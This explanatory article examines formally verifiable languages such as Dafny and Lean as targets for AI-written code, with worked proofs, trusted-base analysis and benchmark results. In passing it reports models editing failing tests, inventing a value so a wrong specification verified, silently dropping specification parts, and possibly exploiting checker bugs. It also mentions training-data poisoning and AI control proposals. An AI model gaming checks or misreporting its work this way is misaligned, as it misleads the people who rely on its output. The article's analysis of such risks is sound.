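# Formally verifiable programming languages as a target for AI-written code

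## What makes a programming language formally verifiable?

A formally verifiable programming language lets a programmer write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, next to the code itself. A program called a checker then accepts or rejects a proof that the code meets the specification. Examples include Dafny, Verus, F* and Lean. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Intel has used Dafny for an encryption library and Amazon has used it for the authorization logic of its cloud.

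*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) starts its history of program verification with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing on checking a large routine, followed by papers from Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. For decades afterwards, proofs took experts so long that very few programmers wrote them. Now that AI systems write both code and proofs, a practical question is whether they should write in a verifiable language instead of Python, C or ordinary Rust. The answer depends a good deal on what a checker does, which one small program can show.

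### Testing and proof

Suppose a function meant to return the largest element of an array of integers keeps a running maximum that starts at zero. It gives the right answer for [3, 7, 5], [10] and [-1, 4], but for [-4, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the array. Tests will miss this bug unless they include an array of only negative numbers.

More tests help, but they can't cover every input. An array of just two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible contents, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, because it leaves the array's length and contents unknown and uses only facts that hold for every allowed array.

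ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a decompressor in Lean, has a good example of the difference between testing code and proving properties of it. The standard for the Zstandard compression format describes an algorithm for building a decoding table and supplies three sample outputs, which the blogger turned into ordinary tests. The Lean code also includes a theorem that, for any list of symbol probabilities, if the function returns a table, the table has the right size and each symbol has the right number of entries.

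### The example in Dafny

Here is the largest-element function in Dafny, with the mistake repaired:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
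    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. The first means that no element exceeds `m` (the arrow `==>` means "implies"). The second means that `m` is an element of the array. Without it, a method that returned a number larger than every element would pass. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a Dafny example file for the same task, includes a proof that two such conditions leave only one possible answer.

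The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here, they describe the loop's progress by stating that `m` is the largest of the first `i` elements. The checker uses these annotations, but they are not part of the running program. In a similar example that finds the smallest element, Misu and colleagues count six lines of annotation for five lines of method body.

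In an example from University of Maryland course notes, Dafny rejects the first line of a method body that has no annotations, because `a[0]` does not exist if the array is empty. Adding a precondition that rules out empty arrays fixes the error. When the notes then add a postcondition, Dafny cannot prove it until the loop has an invariant.

### From a program to formulas

The reasoning behind this comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Its basic notation is now the Hoare triple, usually written

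{P} C {Q}

which means: if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare put the braces around the code instead.) P is the precondition and Q the postcondition.

Each kind of statement has a rule. The one for assignment looks backwards at first sight:

{Q with e in place of x} x := e {Q}

For an assignment `x := e`, whatever must be true of `x` afterward must be true of `e` beforehand. If `i <= n` must hold after `i := i + 1`, then `i + 1 <= n` must hold before it. For a sequence of statements, the checker starts from the postcondition of the last statement and works back to the first. An `if` statement gives one case for each branch.

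Loops are harder because the number of passes isn't known in advance. An invariant gets around this. For an invariant I and a loop condition B, Hoare's rule is that if {I and B} body {I} holds, then {I} while B do body {I and not B} also holds. So an invariant must meet three conditions. It must be true when the loop begins. Each pass must preserve it, provided the loop condition held at the start of that pass. When the loop stops, the invariant and the negation of the loop condition must together imply whatever the program needs next, here the postconditions.

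Applying these rules to `Largest` produces a few logical formulas, called its proof obligations. Let n be the length of the array, and let I(i, m) stand for the three invariant lines together.

```
Entry         n > 0                            implies  I(1, a[0])
Preservation  I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] > m   implies  I(i+1, a[i])
              I(i, m) and i < n and a[i] <= m  implies  I(i+1, m)
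Exit          I(i, m) and i >= n               implies  both postconditions
```

Dafny adds some conditions of its own. Every array access must be within bounds, so I(i, m) and i < n must imply 0 <= i < n. The loop must also end, which Hoare's original triple doesn't require because it only describes what is true if the program finishes. To prove that the loop ends, Dafny looks for a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero. Here, n - i works.

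Now run the obligations by hand on the array [3, 7, 5], where n is 3.

| Moment | i | m | Elements seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 5 |

On entry, the only element seen is 3, which equals `m`, so the invariant holds. On the first pass, a[1] is 7, which exceeds 3, so `m` becomes 7. The elements seen are now 3 and 7; neither exceeds `m`, and one equals it. On the second pass, a[2] is 5, so `m` stays 7 and the invariant still holds. Then `i` is 3, the loop stops, and the elements seen so far are the whole array.

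So far this is a test of one array. To turn it into a proof, we replace the specific numbers with variables. Suppose the invariant holds at some `i` below `n`, and `a[i] > m`. Every earlier element is at most the old `m`, so it is smaller than `a[i]`. The new `m` is `a[i]`, so it is at least as large as every element up to and including position `i`, and it occurs at that position. If instead `a[i] <= m`, `m` stays the same, so it is still at least as large as every element checked and equal to one of them. In both cases `i + 1 <= n` because `i` was below `n`, so the invariant holds at `i + 1`. When the loop ends, the invariant gives `i <= n` and the failed loop condition gives `i >= n`, so `i = n`. Substituting `n` for `i` turns the last two lines of the invariant into the postconditions. This argument doesn't depend on the values 3, 7 and 5, or on the array having three elements.

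The careless version fails at the first step. If `m` and `i` both start at zero, the entry obligation requires one of the first zero elements to equal `m`, which is impossible because there are no elements in that range.

### Who finds the proof, and who checks it

Verifiable languages fall roughly into two families, according to how they deal with the obligations.

Dafny, Verus and F* rely for most of their proofs on an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of formulas about things like arithmetic and arrays. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes this process for Dafny. The verifier translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, whose own tool generates the obligations and passes them to a solver such as Z3. The solver tries to prove a formula by looking for a way to make it false. For the exit obligation,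 it would look for an array and values of `i` and `m` that satisfy both the invariant and `i >= n`, but with some element larger than `m`. If it can show that no such values exist, it has proved the obligation.

When this works, the programmer writes only the annotations, not a proof. When it doesn't, the programmer gets an error message, which may mean that the code is wrong or only that the solver missed a proof. "For all" statements are a common source of trouble because the solver has to pick which cases to try. In a University of Utah course file, a method that calls an array-maximum function fails to verify until the programmer adds an assertion about one element. The assertion helps the solver by mentioning the index at which the "for all" statement is useful.

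Dafny keeps the formulas small by checking one method at a time. When another method calls `Largest`, the checker uses only the `requires` and `ensures` lines and ignores the body. The caller must prove that its array is not empty, and may then assume both postconditions. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the language's beginner's guide, points out that a caller therefore can't use a fact about the body unless a postcondition states it, even if the fact is plainly true, which surprises newcomers.

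Verus applies much the same method to Rust code with added specifications. F* is a functional language, closer in style to mathematics. It combines a solver with the richer types described below.

In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, someone writes out a proof or constructs it with tactics, which are short commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step. Even a complicated or buggy tactic must produce a complete proof in the kernel's own simple language, and the kernel rejects invalid proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, gives this design its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. Trust in a proof depends only on the checking and not on how the proof was found, which is convenient when an AI model writes it. By default, Dafny accepts a successful result from Z3 without a separate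 check of this kind.

The largest-element function looks like this in Lean:

```lean
def largest (a : Array Int) (h : 0 < a.size) : Int :=
  a.foldl max a[0]

theorem largest_correct (a : Array Int) (h : 0 < a.size) :
    (∀ x ∈ a, x ≤ largest a h) ∧ largest a h ∈ a := by
  sorry
```

The function starts with `a[0]` and uses `foldl` to go through the array, keeping the larger of two numbers at each step. The theorem is the specification, and its two halves match Dafny's two `ensures` lines. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean will process the file with a warning, but the theorem remains unproved until real tactics replace `sorry`.

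The proof would go by induction on the elements, showing that after any number of steps, the running value is equal to one of the elements seen so far and at least as large as all of them. This is the loop invariant again, which is still needed in Lean but goes in the proof instead of the program.

The precondition is the argument `h`, a *proof* that the array has at least one element. Every call to `largest` must supply this proof, and Lean accepts `a[0]` only because `h` shows that position 0 exists. This works because Lean has dependent types, which are types that can mention values. In addition to the type for byte arrays that an ordinary language has, Lean has a type for byte arrays of length exactly n, written `{ba : ByteArray // ba.size = n}`, where n may be computed at run time.

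ImperialViolet uses this type in the decompressor. One function reads n bytes and returns an array whose type includes the fact that its length is n. Later the program takes the first byte of a certain kind of block. A short theorem shows that these blocks always have length one, so the program doesn't need to check at runtime that the byte exists. The whole specification of `largest` could likewise go in its return type, as "an integer that belongs to `a` and is at least as large as every element of `a`".

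### What ordinary languages lack

A C compiler will accept `a[0]` for an empty array. The language standard calls the result undefined behaviour, meaning that it places no requirement on what the program does next. Any proof about a C program must first show that the program never has undefined behaviour, because the rest of the proof depends on that.

Arithmetic is a less obvious problem. Dafny's `int` is the unbounded integer of mathematics, while most languages use fixed-size integers. Hoare listed three things a machine might do on overflow: stop, stay at the largest value, or wrap around to zero. If it wraps around, a loop that counts to 300 with an 8-bit counter never ends, because the counter goes from 255 back to 0. The termination proof for `Largest` would then correctly fail.

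Python is hard to verify because the text of a program determines so little of what it does. The comparison `a[i] > m` runs whatever comparison method the objects supply. That method may modify the array or return inconsistent results, and other code can replace it while the program runs. Even with plain numbers, the largest element can depend on the order of the list. Python's built-in `max` returns 1.0 for [1.0, nan] and nan for [nan, 1.0], because every `>` comparison with nan, the standard "not a number" value, is false. A checker needs one fixed meaning for `>`, which the largest-element proof implicitly assumed.

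These languages also have no place for a specification. A comment can hold one, but no tool compares it with the code. An `assert` statement in Python or C does check a condition, but only on one run with one input.

Programs in C or Python can still be proved correct, but the logic has to come from outside the language. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) separates the object language, which the proof is about, from the metalanguage, in which people state and prove claims. For C, these are very different languages, and somebody must first describe C's behaviour in the metalanguage. Lean can serve as both.

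Ordinary languages have some verification, since a type checker is a weak form of it. When a compiler accepts a function declared to return an integer, it has established a simple postcondition for every possible input without running the program. Rust's standard method for finding a maximum goes a little further. Its return type allows for "no result", so callers have to handle the empty case. These guarantees take programmers almost no extra work, because the properties are simple enough to check without invariants or hand-written proofs. Such a checker can't establish that the result is the largest element. Proving properties like that requires the annotations used in Dafny and Lean.

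### The trusted base

Hoare pointed out in a 1969 paper that a proof about a program is only as reliable as the compiler and hardware beneath it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything. It differs between languages but generally includes the following.

- The specification. Lean's reference manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and Lean can settle only the first.
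- Anything the programmer has told the checker to assume. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists `assume` statements, axioms and outside functions whose specifications the checker takes on faith. In Lean, a command prints every axiom on which a theorem depends, including any leftover `sorry`.
- The checker and the logic behind it. For Lean this is chiefly the kernel. For Dafny it is the translation to Boogie, Boogie itself and the solver, which is a lot more code. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, meaning bugs that could let it accept something false. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) shrinks this part by having Boogie produce a certificate for each run. Small kernels fail too: the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (July 2026) describe a flaw that let a malicious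 program get a proof of any statement past the kernel. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category as a precaution, and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels.
- The compiler. The proof is about the source code, while the machine runs a translation. Dafny translates to languages such as C# or Java, and Lean to C, and each of those has a compiler of its own. A verified compiler, which comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source does, takes most of this item off the list.
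- The runtime and any outside libraries. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow that turned up when its author bombarded a verified compression program with random inputs. The fault was in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.
- The operating system, firmware and hardware, both on the machine that checks the proof and on the one that runs the program.

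## Why have an AI write in such a language?

The trusted base has no entry for the programmer, so a verified program is equally trustworthy whether an expert, a student or an AI model wrote it. The case for having AI systems write in verifiable languages rests on this, and goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems write code faster than people can review it.
2. A proof is hard to find but cheap to check.
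3. A checker doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.
4. So people need to read only the specification.

### Code that nobody has time to read

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) assumes that reviewing code, not writing it, now limits software development. It contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of AI-written Rust or C++ with reading a 25-line specification. Few programs will have such a favourable ratio. `Largest` has three lines of contract for five lines of code, and the abstract specification of seL4, an operating system kernel, has 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Still, a specification is usually easier to read than code of the same length, because it leaves out how the program works.

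Many people have stopped reviewing AI-written code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he accepts all of an AI's changes without reading them (though Karpathy takes more care with code that matters to him). Review was never very reliable. Reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private data, for two years.

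AI systems can write thousands of tests and review each other's code, but tests miss inputs that a proof would cover, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) goes further, concluding that once people stop reviewing code, formal specifications are the only scalable way to check that it does what its user wanted. That conclusion is too strong, because testing and review by AI also scale.

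### Hard to find, cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. With two symbols, there are 2^200 strings of length 200, or about 10^60. But checking any one candidate is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a minimal proof language whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

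Splitting a proof in two makes it much easier to find by search. Finding two 100-bit proofs separately means searching 2^100 + 2^100 = 2^101 strings, instead of 2^200 for a single 200-bit proof. But someone has to guess the statement that joins the two halves. Loop invariants are statements of this kind, and language models can be good at guessing them.

In *Prediction*, a blog post on AI and formal verification, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because a wrong guess only wastes time. If the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

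The asymmetry between finding a proof and checking one is clearer in Lean than in Dafny, because Dafny's solver has to search again every time it checks a file. De Moura prefers proof assistants partly because a new version of a solver may fail to verify code that the old version verified.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting a program from an untrusted author because it comes with a proof dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to packet filters, small programs that select network packets for an application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, but a faulty one could corrupt the whole machine. So the kernel published a safety policy, and each filter came with a proof that it obeyed the policy. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran without any safety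 checks and was faster than filters made with the competing methods.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the general method. The consumer, who will run the code, sets a safety policy. The producer computes a proof obligation from the code and the policy, proves it, and sends the proof with the code. The consumer recomputes the obligation and checks that the proof establishes it. Without this second computation, a dishonest producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. If anyone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The proof shows that the program meets the policy, whereas a digital signature only shows who wrote it.

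These early policies covered safety but not correctness. One of Necula's examples is an assembly routine that adds the integers in a list. Its postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would satisfy it. Even for such modest properties, Necula and Lee said the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

### What proofs used to cost

The usual example of that difficulty is the seL4 kernel. A proof in Isabelle shows that its C code behaves as its abstract specification describes. When Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines, according to the group's *Proof Statistics* page. That proof did not cover the boot code or 600 lines of assembly. Kleppmann puts the proof effort at 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day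 for every line of C. Design and coding brought the total to about 25 person-years, though the group thought it could repeat the project in less than ten.

Changes to the code also required changes to the proof. After one change to less than 5% of the kernel, re-verification took about a person-year.

The gap in money was smaller than these figures suggest. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 project, puts seL4's cost at under $400 per line, excluding one-off investments in tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting, cost a third to a half as much. Skilled people were scarcer than money. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Kleppmann adds that for most software, the proof would cost more than the bugs it prevented, partly because users bear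 much of the cost of bugs.

### Whether AI removes the obstacle

In December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to change this calculation. He wrote that models were getting good at writing proofs, though a specialist still had to guide them, and that it seemed reasonable to extrapolate to full automation within a few years. Two months later, de Moura went further and argued that the remaining barrier was the proof tools, no longer the AI. His evidence was a compression library that a general-purpose model had rewritten and verified in Lean.

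Some later evidence supports them. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher had an AI agent write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand, although the agent had that earlier proof to imitate and got occasional hints when it was stuck. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a small group of agents for five weeks on work ranging from application code to processor design, without anyone reviewing the proofs.

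By contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that two reasoning models failed to prove a theorem from seL4 itself. They couldn't use one of the project's specialised tactics correctly, even after several rounds of error messages. But this result involved only one theorem and a few retries, whereas the agent that wrote the compiler proof kept compiling and correcting for days.

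De Moura also writes that verification stops being a cost once AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software, which it can't quite do yet. Hickey measured the extra cost of having an agent specify and verify its own code on five Rust components. The cost rose for all five, by a factor of less than 1.4 for three of them and up to about 2.9 for the others. The sample is tiny (one model, three runs per condition), but the upper end is close to the cost ratio between seL4 and Pistachio. AI makes ordinary code cheaper too, so verified code can become far cheaper than it was and still cost more than unverified code.

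### Who should own the checker?

De Moura wants an open-source checker that no single vendor controls, so that it is independent of the company that supplies the AI. A company that sells both the AI and the checker has a conflict of interest, because its checker determines whether its own model did the job. Independence also matters for security. Someone who poisons a model's training data, or breaks into the service that runs it, could plant subtle flaws in a great deal of software. If the same attacker controls the checker, nothing will catch those flaws.

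De Moura has a stake in this, as chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean and a vice president at Amazon's cloud business. But the argument would apply to any language whose users can run a second checker that someone else wrote. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that users can export Lean proofs to other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents an independent checker that can process all of Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, and runs 20 to 50% slower than Lean's original checker.

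A second checker is useful even if the vendor is honest. Developers can train models by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, and *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of de Moura's slides, warns that such training leads models to exploit every shortcut. A model could exploit a kernel bug like the one in Lean's July 2026 release notes to get an invalid proof accepted, and a second checker might reject that proof. Neither checker can establish that the specification is right, so a person still has to read it if the vendor's model wrote that too.

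### A pipeline that hides the proof language

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes a chatbot that writes code in Dafny but gives the user Python. Its running example is the FibFib sequence, which starts 0, 0, 1, with each later term the sum of the previous three. A model asked directly for an efficient Python version wrote a loop that correctly tracked three terms but returned the wrong one, giving 0 instead of 1 for n = 3. When the failing tests were pointed out, the model sometimes changed the tests.

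Their chatbot, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, works like this instead:

1. The model turns the request into a Dafny specification and describes it to the user in plain English.
2. The user corrects the description until both sides agree.
3. The model writes the code and its annotations. Dafny checks them, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt.
4. Once the proof succeeds, Dafny generates extra tests and compiles the program to Python.

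For FibFib, a specification could look like this:

```dafny
function FibFib(n: nat): nat {
  if n < 2 then 0
  else if n == 2 then 1
  else FibFib(n-1) + FibFib(n-2) + FibFib(n-3)
}

method FastFibFib(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == FibFib(n)
```

The recursive function is very slow because it computes the same terms repeatedly, but it is easy to compare with the definition. It serves as a reference model, a simple program that specifies what a fast one should compute. The AI has to write a loop for `FastFibFib` and prove that it always gives the same answer as the recursive function.

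In a demonstration, the researchers put a typo in the request, writing n-4 instead of n-3. The definition then breaks at n = 3, because it refers to term -1. The model apparently got around this by inventing a fourth starting value. Dafny then accepted the specification, which was consistent but described the wrong sequence. The researchers noticed the extra value in the English summary and corrected the typo. If they had missed it, the chatbot could have delivered a fully proved program for the wrong sequence.

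So the fourth step of the argument doesn't hold here as stated, because the user reads an AI's description of the specification, not the specification itself. Li and colleagues try to guard against bad descriptions by having a model reconstruct a Dafny program from the English alone. But they then use another model call to judge whether the two programs are equivalent, which is weaker than a proof.

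There is a similar gap at the end of the pipeline, where the chatbot has a model tidy up Dafny's hard-to-read Python output and nothing proves that the tidied version behaves the same. Dafny's data types also don't always match Python's. A list containing a number, a string and `None` comes out as a list of custom objects that ordinary Python code can't directly compare with the original values. On a standard set of Python problems, 17 of the 144 programs that reached the end of the pipeline failed the tests, some because of these type mismatches and some because the request was ambiguous.

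These problems are less serious for a company that keeps the Dafny source and has engineers who read it. Misu and colleagues note that Amazon runs Java code generated from Dafny in production.

In the pipeline, Li and colleagues' model used Dafny's error messages to repair its code, even though they are less informative than Lean's display of what remains to be proved. This also counts against one of de Moura's objections to solver-based languages, that a bare pass or fail gives an AI nothing to learn from.

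### Why not just test?

Someone who likes formal verification might still put testing first. If a theorem is false, an AI can spend days looking for a proof that doesn't exist, and its failure won't show whether the theorem is false or the search was inadequate. A random test may find a counterexample in seconds, which is why many Rocq users also use QuickChick, a random testing tool. Testing also helps with properties that have no good mathematical model. For example, programmers can't prove much about how caches and branch prediction will affect a program's speed on several different processors, so they measure the speed with benchmarks.

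Tests can also expose a bad specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in the verifiable language Ada/SPARK. It reports that standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications found defects that the proofs had missed.

These are good reasons to test verified code, and de Moura agrees that testing and proof complement each other, but they are weaker reasons to leave out the proof. Testing and early use of seL4 found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification then found another 144.

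### Software without a specification

A harder objection is that most everyday programs have no specification. Often the only complete description of what a program should do is the program itself, so there is no separate description to verify it against.

One answer is to prove a narrower property. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply proof-carrying code to AI models, treating the model as the untrusted producer. The user picks a safety property from a list once, and the system attaches it as a precondition to every dangerous operation. In their test, GPT-4 had to add a file name to a folder path. Its Python version accepted names like `../../etc/passwd`, which lead out of the folder. Its Dafny version passed the checker on the first attempt, with preconditions that rule out such names. The proof did not cover the rest of the program, which nobody had to specify.

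Some ordinary applications also have a central rule worth stating. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an AI-written online bank built around a conservation rule, roughly that payments move money without creating or destroying it. The same rule and proof still applied after the bank gained scheduled payments, and the rule held in every run. The case study is small, its author judged the code by its output, and the AI sometimes silently dropped parts of specifications longer than a few pages. A proof of the rule also wouldn't show whether the payment page is confusing, but the rule covers the kind of bug a bank would most want to avoid.

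Even a detailed specification can omit an important requirement. De Moura imagines an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key. Requiring a proof that the library runs in constant time would catch this flaw, but requiring only a proof that it encrypts correctly would not, because it does encrypt correctly.

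### Do verified components fit together?

De Moura also claims that verified components can be combined safely. If each has a proof against "a shared specification", their combination is correct by construction, whereas components that only pass their own tests may still fail together.

Hoare's logic has a rule that {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together imply {P} A; B {R}. A must guarantee everything B requires, just as a caller of `Largest` must supply a non-empty array.

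But the rule only covers properties included in the specifications. Suppose that one component returns a price in cents, another expects dollars, and both specifications describe the price as a non-negative integer. The proofs of both components and of their combination succeed, but the shop charges a hundred times too much. The rule also assumes that nothing interferes between A and B. If A guarantees a non-empty array and another thread empties it before B runs, the guarantee no longer holds. Finally, some limits that hold for each program separately don't hold for the combination. For example, two programs that each provably use at most 60% of a computer's memory can still run out of memory when they run together.

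De Moura's claim therefore depends on the specification being "shared", which takes work in a large organisation. Hickey expects teams to write specifications that contradict each other, and proposes a system to detect the conflicts before any agent writes code.

### Proving things about the AI itself

Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same argument to AI systems more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro are drawn to it because even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood. They propose deploying powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, on hardware built to run nothing else. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms and AI tools to turn these into ordinary code. That code would be deployed instead of the networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

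They also argue that nothing else can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a finite computer with a complete formal description. But a proof may be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show a flaw exists. An attacker may also exploit something the description left out.

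*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals, each with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Proving that an AI will never give harmful advice requires a world model, unlike verifying code. The specification of `Largest` relates an output to an input, and the language defines what every line does. "Never give harmful advice" relates an output to what happens to a person afterwards, so a proof would need a formal definition of harm and a good model of people, as well as a way to reason about the AI.

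The guarantee can also be no better than the model. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe under it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is only about 37%.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) doubts that such proofs are possible for very complex systems, and quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate enough world model must be possible. Even if so, people also have to be able to audit the model, and their paper concedes that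 a model of human behaviour may have to give up some accuracy to be understandable.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a more modest option, verifying only what the AI produces, so that the AI itself can remain a black box. When the product is a program, this is proof-carrying code again, and it has the same limit. The proof constrains the program but not the AI, which could do harm in other ways while writing flawless code.

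Safeguarded AI, a large research programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

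## How well do AI models write verified code, and in which languages?

An AI system must write a program, a proof that a checker accepts, and often the specification to produce verified software without an expert's help. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, sets of tasks with mostly automatic grading. The best-known results date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have beaten many of them.

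### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these benchmarks, with 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The paper uses "vericoding" to mean generating verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from an informal request.

The researchers took tasks from older verification benchmarks, collections of ordinary programming problems, and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy. They deleted any existing code and proofs so that a model would have to write them. If a task had only an English description, a language model wrote the formal specification. Language models also translated many specifications from one verifiable language into another. The researchers then removed tasks that didn't compile or failed quality checks, which left 10,868.

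Nine models then had to write the code and proof for each specification, without an English description. When the checker rejected an answer, the model got the error messages and could try again, up to five attempts in all (ten for a hard set about arithmetic on very large numbers). A script rejected known tricks, such as leaving `sorry` in a Lean proof.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
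| Tasks that at least one of the nine models solved | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Tasks that the best single model solved | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the rates in the first row, which no single model achieved. The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%. When the researchers inspected a sample of accepted answers, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

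These rates are now out of date. The benchmark includes VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, of which the nine models together solved 25.4%. *P³* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Pro solved 59.3% of VERINA with ordinary Lean tools, and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together. In October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* described an agent that resolved all 189 tasks by proving or refuting each one. The set-ups differ, so these figures don't form an exact trend, but VERINA, on which most models did poorly in 2025, no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another.

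### Does the ranking reflect the languages?

It would be easy to conclude from the table that AI should write Dafny. But the three columns differ in more than the language.

The languages were tested on different sets of tasks. About a quarter of the Lean tasks in the table come from a set based on NumPy that relies on a Lean feature too new for the models to know well. The models solved 7.6% of these tasks, against 77.9% of the Dafny versions. Without that set, Lean's rate would be about 33% instead of 27%, still far behind Dafny's. The order is the same on the VERINA tasks alone, where the models solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. However, a translated specification may be easier or harder to satisfy than the original, and Bursuc and colleagues found many weak specifications among the Verus translations.

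*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test, with 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as sorting methods, balanced trees and shortest-path algorithms. Experts wrote each specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean and checked that all three versions had the same meaning. The models could revise their answers after seeing the errors the checker reported. A second model then checked that each accepted program used the requested algorithm, since a slow bubble sort satisfies the same specification as a fast merge sort.

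| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Every model still does best in Dafny, but whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. So the tasks explain part of the original ranking but not Dafny's lead.

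Solver automation explains some of that lead. Dafny's solver fills in small proof steps. In Lean the model has to name the right lemma, and Gemini-3 Flash often cited lemmas that don't exist. But Verus uses a solver too, and two of the three models in the table did no better in Verus than in Lean.

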